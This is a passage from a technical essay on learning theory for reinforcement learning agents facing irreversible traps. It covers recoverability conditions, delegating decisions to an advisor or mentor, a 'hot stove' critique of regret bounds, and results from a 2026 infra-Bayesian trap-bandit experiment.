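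Another approach is to assume that agents can recover from their mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) compares an agent that follows the worst policy for t steps and then switches to the best one with an agent that followed the best policy throughout. Agents can recover if the difference in their future discounted value tends to 0 as t grows. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and draws again. If agents can recover in this sense and the discounting meets some technical conditions, Thompson sampling has sub-linear regret on any countable class of environments, but the paper doesn't prove a rate.

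For set-valued hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, Kosoy proved learnability under a similar condition. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever nature does within the limits set by the hypothesis. Putting a cup in the dishwasher is compatible with this condition because the agent can take it out again, but breaking the cup beyond repair violates it.

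Without such an assumption, good long-run learning can be dangerous. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* notes that an agent that becomes optimal in every environment of a general class has to explore all the traps, since any of them might hide a large reward.

Kosoy's 2019 remedy lets the agent hand individual decisions to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and chooses the best long-run action with at least some small fixed probability. The agent follows a policy that is optimal for one of its remaining hypotheses, but delegates when it cannot yet recognise the policy's action as safe. For a finite class of finite MDPs, the discounted regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1/(1 − γ) is 100 million, these expressions are 0.01 and 100, before multiplying by constants that grow with the number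 of hypotheses.

Sub-linear regret may still be too weak a standard when harm is irreparable. If each accident adds 1 to the regret, regret of √T allows 100 accidents in 10,000 rounds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. However, if the class of possible mentor policies is learnable in the standard online sense, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can tend to 0. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this subconstant regret, meaning that the total over all T rounds, not just the average per round, tends to 0 as T grows.

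### The hot stove

Even without traps, an agent with low regret may keep harming itself in ways it could easily avoid. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a hot stove. In a version with the post's numbers, the agent loses 1 whenever it touches the stove. At every step, it also loses 10 if a bad event happens, which it cannot influence. Each hypothesis says that the probability of this event lies between some a and b. The benchmark is therefore a loss of 10b per step, which an agent can guarantee by never touching the stove.

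An agent could instead touch the stove as long as good and bad events strictly alternate, starting with a good one, and never touch it again once the pattern breaks. To keep the pattern going, nature would have to allow good events, each of which spares the agent a loss of 10, while each burn adds a loss of only 1. The agent therefore loses more when nature always makes bad events as likely as the hypothesis permits. In that case it touches the stove at most 2.2 times on average, so its total regret is at most 2.2 against every hypothesis, however long the interaction lasts.

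But if the events alternate forever, the agent burns its hand at every step and loses 6 per step on average, when it could have lost 5. The only true hypothesis is the one that allows any probability from 0 to 1, and its benchmark is a loss of 10. The agent still does better than this benchmark because its good luck elsewhere more than offsets the burns.

A richer class can rule out this behaviour. If the class includes a hypothesis that every other event is good, the benchmark is a loss of 5 per step, and the agent's regret grows by 1 per step. The hypothesis need not predict every event. In another of the post's examples, the event at step n is bad exactly when n has no square factor above 1. No model with finitely many states predicts this sequence, but a simple law predicts that events at multiples of 4 or 9 are good and leaves the others open. The benchmark under this law is a loss of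 6.67 per step, while an agent that touched the stove throughout would lose 7.08, so low regret rules this out.

The post considers a more general fix, a law under which the agent loses at most c per step on average from everything apart from the stove, but it is hard to specify the period for the average. An environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad events violates any law that bounds the average over a fixed period, such as every 100 steps. A law that bounds the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on γ, and laws of that kind can make learning impossible. For example, under such a law the stove might burn the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turn things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending about half of its effective lifetime touching the stove.

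Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent might touch the stove in order to explore. An agent that can learn has to test hypotheses under which a seemingly bad action sometimes has good results, and early experiments with chemicals may have looked just as foolish. The post's author answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times, and that unrelated good luck should not cancel what it had learned. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound does not guarantee that the agent avoids the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would avoid it. An optimistic algorithm such as UCB would not touch the stove unless doing so were the best action under some plausible hypothesis.

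Kosoy then looked for a stricter requirement that would exclude needless burns. One proposal was to require that the agent's behaviour converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise disturbs the true hypothesis. Kosoy withdrew it because several hypotheses can be true at once, and in general no single policy is optimal for all of them. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never rule out every way in which doing so might help. This explains occasional tests, but the agent in the example touches the stove at every step and still meets the bound. To prevent that, a designer has to examine the algorithm as well as its regret.

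### The first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes, where an action does not affect later options.

The agent stores its beliefs as a set of pairs, each made up of a weighted probability distribution over histories and a constant. A policy's value under a pair is its weighted expected reward plus the constant, and the agent chooses the policy whose lowest value over all pairs is highest. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of each distribution that is consistent with what happened. It adds the expected reward from the excluded histories to the constant and rescales all the pairs together.

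The constants keep the agent following its original plan. Suppose the observation had probability 0.8 under one distribution and 0.2 under another, and the excluded histories would have yielded a reward of 0 under the first and 1 under the second. If the rest of a policy earns v₁ under the first distribution and v₂ under the second, its values under the two pairs are 0.8v₁ and 0.2v₂ + 0.8 before rescaling. The first value is never larger, so the agent maximises v₁, as its best plan before the observation would have done. Without the weights and constants, it would maximise the smaller of v₁ and v₂ and might abandon that plan.

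With a single pair, the agent exactly matched an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits, which is a check on the code. In another test, one arm paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second arm, whose probability of paying is at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues note that this involves no learning and that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

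They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and correctly took only the opaque box whenever the accuracy exceeded 0.55.

The main experiment is a "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of -1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that choose actions greedily or by Thompson sampling. They measured regret against the best policy for the actual world, not against a maximin value.

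| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.60 | 960.00 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.80 | 124.80 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.20 | 950.40 |
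| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.60 | 40.00 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.60 | 6.82 |

The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only over Bayesians whose prior is badly wrong. With the correct prior, the greedy Bayesian does equally well in the mostly risky setting. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the risky arm. Each pull of that arm then adds 9.6 to the regret on average, so the median infra-Bayesian run contains one risky pull. At these values, a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm gives rewards more often would avoid the risky arm if its prior probability of risk were above 4%, but the experiment used 1%.

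In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. It loses 0.4 per pull by staying with the worse arm. That arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so the agent never learns that its world is safe, and its regret grows linearly. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are also linear.

The experiment shows that the update rule works in a small program and that worst-case planning can protect an agent from a bad prior. It doesn't test learning under irreversible damage, because the agent can switch arms after a catastrophe and carry on as before. It doesn't test learnability either. To test that, the class would have to include the safe worlds as separate hypotheses, and the agent would have to earn close to 0.7 per pull in them in the long run. The agent would then need to try the suspect arm on the order of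 100 times to find out whether it is safe. In a risky world, 100 tries cause at least one catastrophe with probability 63%.
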